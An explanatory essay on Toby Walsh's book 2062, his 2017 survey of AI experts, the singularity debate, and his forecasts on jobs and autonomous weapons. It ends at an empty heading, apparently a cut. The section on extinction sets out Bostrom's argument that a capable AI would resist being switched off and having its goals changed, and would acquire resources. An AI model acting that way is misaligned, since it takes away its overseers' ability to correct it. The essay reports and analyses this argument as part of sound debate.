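# Toby Walsh's book 2062: The World that AI Made and the expert survey behind it

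## The 2017 survey and where the year 2062 comes from

*2062: The World that AI Made* (2018), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, is a book for general readers about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to work, war, politics and private life. The year in the title comes from a survey Walsh ran in January and February 2017. He asked 301 researchers in AI and robotics, and 548 readers of a news site, when computers would be able to do most human jobs as well as people, and which occupations machines were likely to take over within two decades. The researchers' median answer for when the chance of such a computer would reach 50% was roughly 2062.

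Walsh, who is British, studied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge and took his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1990. After research posts in several European countries, he became a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. His technical work is in automated reasoning, the part of AI concerned with getting computers to draw inferences and solve problems under logical constraints. He came to the social effects of AI later. His first popular book, *It's Alive!* (2017), was mostly a history of the technology, and readers kept asking him what AI would do to society, so he wrote *2062* to answer them.

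### The studies Walsh wanted to check

By 2017, almost every discussion of automation included the estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk. It came from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and labelled 37 of them by hand as automatable and the rest as not. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on nine O\*NET scores for those occupations, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the classifier to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment.

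Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and their time frame was loose, "perhaps a decade or two". They did test the classifier, by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But that test only shows that the labels follow a pattern. If the people who produced the labels at the Oxford workshop shared a mistaken idea of what computers could do, the classifier's predictions for the other 632 occupations would reflect the same mistake. Walsh saw this weakness and decided to ask hundreds of people about the same 70 occupations.

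He also wanted to repeat a survey about dates, which the philosophers Müller and Bostrom had sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the results. Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, meaning half of them gave an earlier year and half a later one.

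Walsh distrusted the sample. Of the 170 people who replied, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field that aims to build general intelligence directly, while most AI researchers work on narrower tasks. Only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. He guessed that researchers outside the AGI community would be more cautious. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had acted on a similar hunch in March 2016, when he asked Fellows of the main American AI association a single question about when "superintelligence" would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts.

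### How the survey worked

Walsh describes the survey's participants in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). The AI experts were 200 people who had published papers at two selective conferences, one in 2015 and the other in 2011. The robotics experts were 101 people who were fellows of the field's professional society or had published at the field's leading conference in 2016. For comparison, he recruited 548 readers of The Conversation, a site where academics write news and comment, through a link in an article he wrote about a poker program.

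The questionnaire had eight questions. Seven of them covered the 70 occupations, ten at a time, and respondents marked each occupation as at risk of automation within two decades or not. Walsh ordered these questions using the ranking from Frey and Osborne's classifier. The first contained the five occupations that the classifier rated most at risk and the five it rated safest, the second contained the next five from each end, and so on until the seventh, which contained the occupations from the middle of the ranking. That way, respondents saw the easy cases first and were less likely to give up. The ten occupations within a question appeared in random order, each with a link to a description of the work.

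The eighth question was the one about HLMI, and it used the same definition and three probabilities as Müller and Bostrom's survey. Müller and Bostrom had let people pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never", while Walsh offered eight options: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, and never.

So nobody who took the survey could have answered "2062". Walsh obtained his medians by interpolation, which means estimating a value between two known points. Let F(a) be the share of respondents who chose year a or something earlier. If F is below one half at option a and at or above one half at the next option b, the median lies between them, at

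median = a + (b − a) × (0.5 − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 38 of 100 respondents choose 2050 or earlier and 63 choose 2075 or earlier. Reaching the halfway point of 50 takes 12 of the 25 people who chose 2075. The calculation assumes that those 25 people's real opinions are spread evenly between 2050 and 2075, so it places the median 12/25 of the way through that 25-year period, at 2062.

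### What the experts and the readers answered

The table has the medians for Walsh's three groups, with Müller and Bostrom's overall figures in the last column.

| Chance that HLMI exists | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers of The Conversation | 2012/13 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 | 2075 |

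The experts' year for a 50% chance was more than two decades later than the readers', and their year for a 90% chance was about half a century later. The readers' year for a 50% chance was almost exactly the one Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given.

Walsh's guess about the AGI conference explains only part of this. In Müller and Bostrom's breakdown, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the AGI participants and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three groups. The most-cited authors, the nearest match to Walsh's AI experts, gave a median of 2050, 11 years earlier than his. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the surveys treated answers of "never". Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages (4% of respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance, and 16.5% for a 90% chance), whereas Walsh's cumulative curves run on to "never" and so appear to count them,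 which would push his medians later.

The groups were closer on occupations. Robotics experts marked an average of 29.0 of the 70 as at risk, AI experts 31.1 and readers 36.5. Walsh compared these averages with t-tests, which give the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ. The probability was 0.096 for the two groups of experts, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05, and below 0.0001 for either group of experts against the readers. Experts and readers did differ, then, but only by five to eight occupations. The standard deviation within each group, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average, was more than ten, so many experts must have marked more occupations than the typical reader.

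The experts and the readers disagreed most about professional jobs. Only 12% of the experts thought economists' jobs were likely to be automated within two decades, compared with 39% of the readers. The figures were 6% and 33% for electrical engineers, 6% and 30% for civil engineers, and 31% and 54% for technical writers. The groups also differed by around 20 percentage points on each of lawyers, law clerks, marketing specialists, physicians and surgeons. Walsh sided with the experts in the four cases he discussed at length. For instance, he thought technical writers had little to fear because computers could manage short news reports but were far from writing long, detailed documents. Frey and Osborne had labelled technical writing as automatable, and their classifier gave it an 89% probability of automation.

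People who expected HLMI later also tended to mark fewer occupations. Walsh interpreted this link to mean that experts see more technical obstacles than non-experts do, in manipulation, common-sense reasoning and language understanding, and therefore expect fewer occupations to be automated and HLMI to arrive later. He concluded that society may have more time to prepare than the public fears, and that researchers should dampen public expectations, since funding for AI had collapsed before when results fell short of hopes.

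The experts' later date is evidence that there is more time only if the experts judge the date better than the readers do. That is plausible for the near term and for technical detail, but less obvious for a date 45 years away, because an expert knows the current obstacles well but has no special knowledge of how long they will last. Müller and Bostrom warned in their own introduction that predictions about AI are often not very accurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. A survey of what experts believe can't settle whether they are right, and Walsh had no track record of earlier forecasts to check his respondents against.

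### From 2061 and 2065 to 2062

The journal paper gives 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the robotics experts, but never 2062. In the book, Walsh treats the experts as one group. A passage quoted by the review site Mal Warwick on Books puts their median for a 90% probability at 2112, while the paper gives 2109 and 2118 for the two groups.

Both of the book's years come out if one weights the two medians by the size of the groups:

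(200 × 2061 + 101 × 2065) / 301 ≈ 2062.3

(200 × 2109 + 101 × 2118) / 301 ≈ 2112.0

A plain average of the two medians would give 2063 and 2113.5, which fits less well. Walsh most likely pooled all 301 experts and recalculated the medians. The arithmetic doesn't prove this, because the median of a combined group need not equal the weighted average of the separate medians, but his own descriptions support it. He told Michael Brooks in an interview for *Baku* magazine that he had surveyed 300 colleagues and that 2062 was the midpoint of the dates they gave.

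The introduction to *Artificial intelligence* (2019), an interview by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says Walsh chose 2062 because his daughter would then be as old as he was when he wrote the book. This is compatible with the survey explanation. Walsh told Brooks that the median came first, and that the coincidence with his daughter's age "cemented" it as the title because he thought of the book as being more about her future than his.

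### How much weight the numbers can bear

Walsh reports no response rates, so we can't tell how the 301 experts differ from the colleagues who ignored his invitation. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the AGI participants replied, but only 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek AI association's members did. These differences suggest why response rates matter, since people with strong views about HLMI may be keener to respond. In the 2017 preprint of *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh writes that he kept sending questionnaires to the robotics researchers until he had at least 100 replies, a detail he dropped from the journal version. He does not say how many he sent.

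The readers who took the survey were volunteers, not a representative sample of "the public". Among readers of The Conversation, 85% have a degree, 40% report an income of $100,000 or more and over a third live in Australia. They also reached the questionnaire through a link in Walsh's article, which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished on its blog. The article begins with a list of games that people have lost to machines, from backgammon to Go, and cites the 47% estimate shortly before the link. Immediately after the link, it names taxi driver, truck driver and radiographer as jobs already "under threat". Reading this probably made people more likely to mark an occupation as at risk. The recruitment could therefore explain part of the gap between experts and readers, but there is no way to tell from the survey how much.

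Walsh reports 548 responses from readers, but his table of occupations lists only 473. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* notes that the reason is unclear. Perhaps 75 people skipped some of the occupations. The difference between experts and readers is clear enough that 75 missing responses are unlikely to change the conclusion.

Walsh's 70 labels and the original ones are also based on slightly different questions. Walsh describes Frey and Osborne's labels as judgements about risk over the next two decades. But Frey and Osborne had asked themselves whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform the tasks of the job, given enough data, and they gave a positive label only where they thought *all* the tasks were automatable. Their question was about complete automation with the technology of 2013. Walsh finds his experts more cautious than the original labels, with about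 30 occupations against 37, but some of the difference may be due to the wording. The readers' median of 37 matches the original count exactly, but because the questions differed, the match is weak evidence that either group was right.

The biggest weakness in the evidence for the title year is the gap between the options 2050 and 2075, because both expert medians fall inside it. An expert whose own guess was 2055 could tick 2050 as the nearest option, or 2075 if the options meant "by this year". Interpolation assumes that everybody used the second reading. If people ticked the nearest option instead, the same ticks in the invented example above would give a median of about 2075. The answers firmly support the conclusion that fewer than half of the experts chose 2050 or earlier for even odds, and at least half chose 2075 or earlier. Any single year between those two depends on the method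 of calculation, and the four-year difference between the AI and robotics experts' medians means very little.

The 90% medians are even less reliable. Both lie beyond 2100, where the only dated option was "after 2100", with no upper limit. Interpolating there requires an assumed end point, and Walsh does not say which he used. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 45 of 100 people choose 2100 or earlier, 35 choose "after 2100" and 20 choose "never". The median is 2107 if the open period ends in 2150 and 2114 if it ends in 2200. We can safely conclude from 2109, 2118 or the book's 2112 only that more than half of the experts would not put the chance at 90% before the twenty-second century.

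### What "2062" does and does not mean

Most people encountered the survey result in a much simpler form. Walsh's own university, UNSW (2018), ran the headline that AI "will match human intelligence by 2062". An endorsement on Booktopia's page for *2062* describes machines surpassing humans "in all forms of general intelligence" and gives a single year as the experts' estimate of when. Walsh himself contributed to this simplification, writing in the first chapter of the German edition of *2062* (2019) that machines will be as intelligent as we are at some point around 2062.

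A fair summary of the survey is that half of the experts gave a year no later than about 2062 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The expert in the middle of the sample thought it as likely as not that HLMI would still be missing at the end of 2062, which is different from expecting it by then. Half of the others gave a later year for even odds, some of them much later. Walsh was more careful about this in an interview with Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, PM&C's *Behavioural economics*, where he stressed that the answers varied greatly and said that 8% of his colleagues had answered "never".

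Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by what a machine can do at work, so the experts were not asked about intelligence "like ours" either. They left a general human level out of the definition because they found the idea elusive and expected some respondents to resist it. The machine has to match a typical human in most professions, which is a good deal easier than surpassing people in all forms of general intelligence. In another respect the bar is higher than the headline implies, because many professions are physical. A program that out-argued every lawyer but could not fit a pipe or lift a patient might strike people as highly intelligent and still fall short of HLMI, depending on how one counts professions. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should perhaps have specified whether "most" referred to most kinds of profession or to the professions in which most people work. Walsh kept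 their ambiguous wording so that he could compare his results with theirs. Katja Grace and colleagues, who had polled machine-learning researchers in 2016, used a stricter definition under the same name, so their dates and Walsh's are forecasts of different events.

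## The book's case that machines will overtake people, but not suddenly

The book takes its date from the survey and is about what happens to people after that date. La Trobe University Press published the 336-page book in August 2018 with the Melbourne publisher Black Inc. The first of its eleven chapters introduces *Homo digitalis*, Walsh's name for the digital successor to *Homo sapiens*. In most of the others, Walsh announces the end of something: us, consciousness, work, war, human values, equality, privacy, politics, the West. He said in UNSW's *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018) that the book "ignores the technology" and is about where AI will take us. He looks one or two centuries past the arrival of thinking machines, and doesn't describe the gadgets of that time because they would sound like magic.

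He also told UNSW that the future depends on choices people make now. The first chapter, however, begins with the prediction that another species will replace ours, as ours replaced the Neanderthals.

### From speech to shared code

Neanderthals had DNA 99.7% identical to ours and brains that were, if anything, larger, so Walsh looks elsewhere for the human advantage. His best candidate is language, though he admits that we may never know for certain. *Homo sapiens* began to develop it about 100,000 years ago. Without speech, one person has to show another how to carve a spearhead, and much of what anyone knows dies with them. Evolution is also a kind of learning, but it is slower. Cattle, for example, have never evolved to store hay. With speech, a hunter can explain how to stalk a deer to someone who has never seen it done. Writing extended this to people out of earshot, and printing made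 books cheap. Copying a single Bible by hand had taken more than a hundred days.

Anthropologists use the term collective learning for the way a group knows more with each generation, even if its members are no cleverer. Walsh's own term, co-learning, means that every member of a group acquires whatever any one member learns. People can do this only in part, because they have to turn thoughts into words and back again, and some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are very hard to put into words. A computer can instead send another computer a copy of its code, which runs at once and never degrades. Walsh's examples are Apple's phones, which pool what they learn about recognising speech, and Tesla's cars. If one Tesla learns to avoid a shopping trolley rolling across a car park, the rest of the fleet can soon do it too.

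Two older ideas explain why shared code is so powerful. In the 1930s, Alan Turing worked out that a single machine could run any program, so a computer needs only new instructions to do a new job. The second idea is that instructions are data. On the Z80, an early microprocessor, the code 87 means "add" and 76 means "stop". A program can change its data, so it can change itself. Walsh describes machine learning as a program that does this repeatedly and keeps the changes that improve its performance.

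It is less clear what *Homo digitalis* is. According to The Tribune, the new species will be both biological and digital, living in our brains and in a wider digital space. But according to Mal Warwick on Books, Walsh thinks a brain connected to a machine would mostly slow the machine down, and that copying a mind into a computer may be impossible. These are the two obvious ways for people to become *Homo digitalis*. If neither works, the new species would seem to be our replacement rather than our successor.

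### The other machine advantages

Walsh lists six more advantages. The skull limits human memory, and the birth canal limits the size of the skull, while anyone can add memory to a computer. Neurons fire fewer than 100 times a second, whereas processors went from 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to about 5 billion. The brain uses 20 of the body's 100 watts and can't draw more, while a laptop can draw up to 60 watts and pass extra work to a data centre. Computers also don't sleep or forget, and emotion doesn't impair their decisions. Walsh grants that sleep and forgetting can be useful, and suggests that programmers could build in either.

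The speed figures put computers ahead of the brain by 50 million to one, which exaggerates their advantage because the brain does a huge number of things at once. Walsh notes that processors have barely gained raw speed in recent years and now improve by doing more in parallel.

The German edition understates the power used by the world's seven billion brains. It gives a figure of about 14 gigawatts and puts computers at some 200 gigawatts, more than ten times as much. At 20 watts each, the brains use 140 gigawatts, so computers use only about 1.4 times as much. The missing zero could just as easily be a translator's or typesetter's mistake as Walsh's. His main point still holds, because people can build more power stations for computers but can't do the same for brains.

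Nearly everything on the list is a matter of quantity, whether of memory, speed, power or hours. Walsh begins his case against a sudden takeover by arguing that more of these isn't enough.

### Why he doubts the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that their intelligence runs far beyond ours. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gave six arguments against this, though Walsh still expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years. He is more cautious in the book. In the passage excerpted by the Indian news site Scroll.in, he thinks that even matching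 humans will take at least half a century and perhaps more than a century, although the book's title names a year only 44 years after its publication. Mal Warwick on Books counts ten reasons in the book why a singularity isn't inevitable. The first three come from the 2016 paper.

The book's best-known argument against a sudden leap is that a dog still couldn't play chess or compose a sonnet however much its brain was sped up. It would only think a dog's thoughts faster. Intelligence also takes experience, common sense and the ability to apply ideas from old situations to new ones, which a faster processor doesn't provide.

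Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered the paper point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He objects that nobody has run the experiment, and that speed sometimes makes the difference between failing and succeeding. He points out that an old Intel 286 chip is too slow to recognise live speech, but a fast enough version could do it. I think many readers will find a reply that starts from a cleverer animal more convincing.

 

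*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's argument that an artificial general intelligence might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that rate, a machine with the abilities of a good scientist would do a century of thinking in about 53 minutes, though its experiments would not run any faster. The dog argument doesn't apply to this machine, because it rules out only reaching human quality through speed alone, and this machine's thinking is of human quality before it is sped up.

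Walsh next asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. People differ, so it isn't obvious whose intelligence a machine has to exceed, and a machine cleverer than its designers might still fail to build one cleverer than itself. He thinks the tipping point is unlikely to be below our level, since we could then simulate a machine at that point and start the process today, but it could be far above. The human level does matter somewhat in Good's argument, because that is roughly where machines could take over the work of designing machines, but that doesn't guarantee that each new design will be much better than the last.

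Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is about exactly this. AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then stall, and a system could go on improving forever without getting very far. Suppose its intelligence starts at 1, the first redesign adds 1/2, and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before. After n redesigns, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ.

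Ten redesigns bring it to 1.999, and more redesigns would never bring it to 2. If each redesign instead made the system 10% better than the last version, fifty would bring it to about 117. Believers in a singularity assume something like the second pattern.

A ceiling can still be high, however. If a system starts at 1, the first redesign adds g, and each later gain is r times the previous one, with r below 1, the total approaches 1 + g/(1 − r). If the first gain is still 1/2 but each later gain is 99% of the one before, the limit is 51 times the starting level.

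Yampolskiy adds that shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, although it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. If each term is the gain from one redesign, 12,367 redesigns is hardly an explosion, but they could still happen quickly. A system that redesigned itself every hour would finish them in about 17 months.

Mathematics can't settle which pattern AI will follow. The philosopher David Thorstad later made a similar case from the history of technology, where good ideas tend to become harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper adds that it would take extraordinary evidence to support the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than any human within years or months, and that Thorstad finds too little of it.

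Walsh also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. A program that plans a delivery route by trying every possible order of stops would go from 20 stops to 22 with the same speed-up. Some problems, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop, are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

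Walsh concedes that many of these results concern worst cases, and that rules of thumb are often good enough for AI. Yampolskiy accepts the limits but replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, and that physical limits may be too distant to matter. People face the same mathematical limits. The argument shows that no machine can do everything, but it doesn't rule out a machine that can do far more than people.

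### Can AI improve AI?

Another objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns tasks. Walsh considers this one of his strongest objections, and Yampolskiy calls it probably the strongest of the six. In the Scroll.in excerpt, Walsh's example is Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. Learning to do this did not improve the program's learning algorithm, which humans still had to improve by thinking hard. The distinction also explains how Walsh can write in chapter one that programs change themselves and later that nobody has built a self-improving machine.

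Yampolskiy replies that AI research is itself one of the tasks. A machine better than people in every domain would also be better at computer science, so it would improve its successor if improvement is possible at all. He admits that this possibility remains speculation. A singularity would also require each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, an assumption the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

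Walsh's first chapter also implies that change could be sudden even if machines don't improve themselves. If computers share whatever any one of them learns, a skill that took decades to develop can spread to millions of machines almost overnight. Walsh writes that the speed at which *Homo digitalis* spreads will surprise us. His arguments against a singularity concern how fast the best machine improves, and they give no reason to expect those improvements to spread slowly to other machines.

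### Extinction and "stupid" AI

People fear a singularity partly because they would have no time to monitor or control what they had built. Walsh thinks such a runaway is unlikely, and he rates the odds of robots wiping out humanity as virtually nil, as Mal Warwick on Books paraphrases him. He cites a 2017 *Times Higher Education* survey in which fifty Nobel laureates ranked nuclear war, disease, ignorance and Donald Trump, among other things, as bigger threats than AI. The survey is weak support, because a Nobel prize doesn't make someone an expert in AI, and a threat can rank below others and still be far from negligible.

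Most of the dangers Walsh warns about require only "the stupid AI we have today". In a 2019 DW interview, he said that people should fear the stupidity of machines, because we are already handing decisions to systems that may be racist or sexist. He said machines have no consciousness or desires of their own and "do only what we tell them to do", but we don't always think through what we are telling them.

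In a section of his book's first chapter, whose German heading means "Computers do more than one orders them to", Walsh accepts that a computer only follows its code, but says this is only superficially true. Nobody programmed AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, with the moves that surprised the grandmasters. It found them by playing millions of games against itself. So the 2019 remark holds for the goal people set a machine, but not for how the machine reaches it.

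In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that we should take the risk of human extinction seriously even if machines never become conscious or come to hate us. He argues that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever the goal, the machine would have reason to avoid being switched off, stop people from changing the goal and acquire resources, because all of these help it succeed. A sufficiently capable machine might then destroy humanity as a side effect.

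Walsh accepts the first step of Bostrom's argument, that people may give machines badly chosen instructions. He treats this mainly as a problem of machines too stupid for the responsibility we give them, whereas Bostrom argues that a bad goal becomes more dangerous as the machine gets better at pursuing it. Machines' lack of desires and consciousness does not answer that argument. Slow progress would partly answer it, because people would have a chance to find and correct bad goals while the machines were still weak enough to stop.

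## What the book predicted about work, war, equality and privacy

Walsh's chapters on work, war, equality and privacy are mostly about machines that fall far short of superintelligence. In them he mixes forecasts with demands. For example, he forecasts that soldiers will probably lose their jobs to machines by 2062, and he demands that by then people find it morally unacceptable for machines to decide who dies.

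### Work: closed and open jobs

Walsh would not forecast how many jobs automation will destroy. "We have no real idea about the number of jobs at risk," he writes, as quoted by Mal Warwick on Books. He told an Australian Senate committee in 2018 that there might be fewer jobs in future or more, according to the Australian Computer Society's article *The unexpected jobs AI will obliterate*. Estimates like Frey and Osborne's 47% count jobs that machines might be able to do. Predicting unemployment would also require knowing which of those jobs are worth automating, how many new jobs the technology creates, and how trade, retirement and working hours change.

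Walsh's example of a job not worth automating is bicycle repair. The work is fiddly and badly paid, so a robot that could do it would cost far more than the person it replaced. In a 2019 interview with The Week, he said that many jobs in India also pay too little for computers to replace them, though call centres would be automated. Low pay protects jobs only while robots stay expensive relative to wages. It protects office work less, since a program costs very little to copy.

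Walsh also distinguishes closed jobs from open ones. A closed job, such as window cleaning, has a fixed amount of work. If a machine lets each cleaner wash twice as many windows, a town needs half as many cleaners. In an open job, demand grows as automation makes the work cheaper.

Economists would describe the difference with the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Suppose a tool multiplies each worker's output by p, and the price falls in proportion. Customers then buy pᵉ times as much, and the number of workers changes by a factor of

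pᵉ / p = pᵉ⁻¹.

If output per worker doubles and e is 0, half the workers lose their jobs, as with the window cleaners. If e is 0.5, about 71% of them keep their jobs, and if it is 1.5, employers need 41% more workers. The formula stops working once a machine can do the whole job, because machines then meet any extra demand. An open job is therefore safe only while part of it still needs a person, and HLMI is defined as the point at which most professions no longer need one.

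In BusinessThink's *AI at work*, a recent podcast from the UNSW Business School, Walsh says that a company whose staff save 10% of their time can either cut a tenth of its workforce or use the time to improve its product. He recommends improving the product, because competitors will be improving theirs.

His most accurate warning was about people at the start of their careers. In 2018 he asked the senators how anyone would enter the legal profession if clerks' jobs were the easiest to automate. In the podcast he cites a *Financial Times* chart showing that adverts for graduate jobs in Britain and the US fell by 30% in three years. Adverts are a rough guide to hiring, and Walsh warns of "AI washing", where managers blame AI for layoffs caused by their own mistakes. Payroll data are better evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported in August 2025 that US employment of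 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

Students seem to have noticed, and fewer now enrol in computer science at US universities. Their choices reflect their expectations of the job market, which may be wrong. If programming turns out to be an open job, some of those who avoided the subject will have chosen badly.

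Walsh's predictions about individual occupations were less accurate. In the survey paper, he supported his view that technical writers were safe by citing an official US projection that their numbers would grow by 10–14% over a decade. By 2025 the same government bureau expected growth of a few per cent at most. Walsh thought the occupation was protected because computers could not write long technical documents. It still exists, but language models now routinely write such documents. In the podcast he says that AI can perhaps already write most contracts.

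He made the opposite mistake with radiology, telling the senators that the job was "probably going to disappear" because machines would read X-rays faster, more cheaply and more accurately. He gave no date, so the forecast could still come true, but in 2026 hospitals still employ radiologists, many of whom use AI. Cheaper readings can lead doctors to order more scans, which would make radiology a more open job than he assumed. He also thought most truck, taxi and Uber drivers might soon be out of work. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but most drivers still have jobs.

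This mixed record supports his original reluctance to give a number. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, still find it very difficult to know which occupations will thrive or struggle. They expect AI to change the value of human expertise, and they consider scenarios from gradual automation to a world where human labour is obsolete.

Walsh hoped for a "Second Renaissance", in which machines do the dull and dangerous work and people have time for art, family and community. He writes in the book that the jobs that remain would be "the most human ones". In 2020 he told the Goethe-Institut, in *A golden age of philosophy*, that workers won the weekend from the gains of the Industrial Revolution, and that a four-day week could come from the AI revolution. He cited company trials in which people got as much done in four days as in five.

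However, companies volunteer for such trials, and the most likely to do so are those that can save a day by cancelling meetings, which a hospital ward can't do. Walsh also says that workers had to demand the weekend, so technology alone would not bring about his Renaissance unless someone decided that the gains should go to workers as free time.

### War and the campaign for a ban

In *The one job that will disappear by 2062*, an excerpt from the book on the Indian news site ThePrint, Walsh writes that he especially fears the automation of one job, fighting wars. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Walsh expected simple ones in less than a decade, because a Predator drone already flew itself much of the time and replacing the soldier who fires its missiles would be a small technical step. He expected an arms race to follow. He also forecast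 that by 2062 the US Air Force would have more drone pilots than all its other pilots put together, which is hard to reconcile with machines taking over the fighting.

Walsh argues for a ban on autonomous weapons partly on moral grounds. He says we give up part of our humanity if we let a machine without compassion decide who lives, and that war should never become easy for politicians. He also argues that autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction. An attacker used to need an army, which had to be persuaded, trained, fed and paid, but one programmer could control thousands of drones. Unlike a nuclear bomb, such a drone needs no rare material, only face-recognition software and a few grams of explosive. Walsh calculates that if someone drove 10,000 of these drones into New York and only one in ten worked, they could still kill a thousand people within minutes.

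Walsh also calls autonomous weapons "weapons of error". Robots first succeeded in factories, where engineers control the surroundings, and a battlefield is a very different environment. He cites an investigation that found that nearly nine out of ten people who died in US drone strikes in the Hindu Kush were not the intended targets. A human made the final decision in those strikes, and Walsh fears that a machine would make the wrong decision almost every time.

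The "nearly nine out of ten" figure comes from The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, which drew on leaked documents about Operation Haymaker, a US campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Walsh dates the investigation to November 2016, but Fortune (2015) covered it in October 2015. The figure applies to one five-month period. From January 2012 to February 2013, the airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom no more than 35 were the named targets, so at least 82% of the dead were not.

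That is a share of deaths, but Walsh treats it as a rate of mistaken decisions. If a missile kills its target and nine armed companions, 90% of the dead were not the target, even though nobody was misidentified. Reporters who worked on the investigation didn't assume that the others were all civilians. According to ProPublica's *What You Need to Know About the Latest Drone Revelations*, it isn't clear who they were. The pilots also hadn't chosen the targets, since approval went up a chain of officials to the president. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a human pilot errs, let alone how often a machine would. It does suggest another problem for autonomous weapons, because an army that often doesn't know whom it has killed has no reliable record from which a machine could learn to tell fighters from civilians.

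Walsh was already campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons before the book came out. He helped organise a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers warned of an arms race, and a 2017 letter in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies urged the UN to act.

Opponents of a ban could cite the attractions Walsh himself lists: the weapons will have superhuman accuracy, obey every order and never commit atrocities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines without fear or anger might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. If so, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Walsh's argument that the weapons make mistakes answers this for the machines of 2018, but it weakens as the technology improves. His moral argument and his warning about mass killing do not depend on machines making mistakes, so the case for a ban will have to rest more on them.

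A ban would also be hard to enforce. The same drone can be remote-controlled or autonomous depending on its software, which an inspector can't see from outside. Walsh points out that anyone could build these weapons from parts on sale, which makes the threat worse and the ban harder to police. Still, a law can deter armies and arms companies from making them by the million, even if it can't stop every terrorist. Walsh cites as a precedent the ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

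Events have largely confirmed Walsh's forecast of an arms race. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, a weakness he had identified as a reason for armies to want autonomy. Both sides have used drones that lock on to a target and fly the last stretch by themselves. These drones aren't fully autonomous when a person chooses the target, but making them so would take little more than a change of software.

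His demand for a ban on autonomous weapons has gained support but has not become law. In the book he counted 23 countries in favour. By November 2026, more than 100 wanted new law on these weapons, though some may not have wanted a complete ban. They met in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the ban on blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*.

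The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, and Russia objected. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed only to a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Talks will continue until 2028, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the US and Russia.

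Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as opponents of nuclear weapons did in 2017. Walsh writes that we have "banned nuclear weapons", but no nuclear-armed country has joined that treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia and the US would likewise not bind them, though it might still create some of the moral stigma he wants.

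### Who owns the robots

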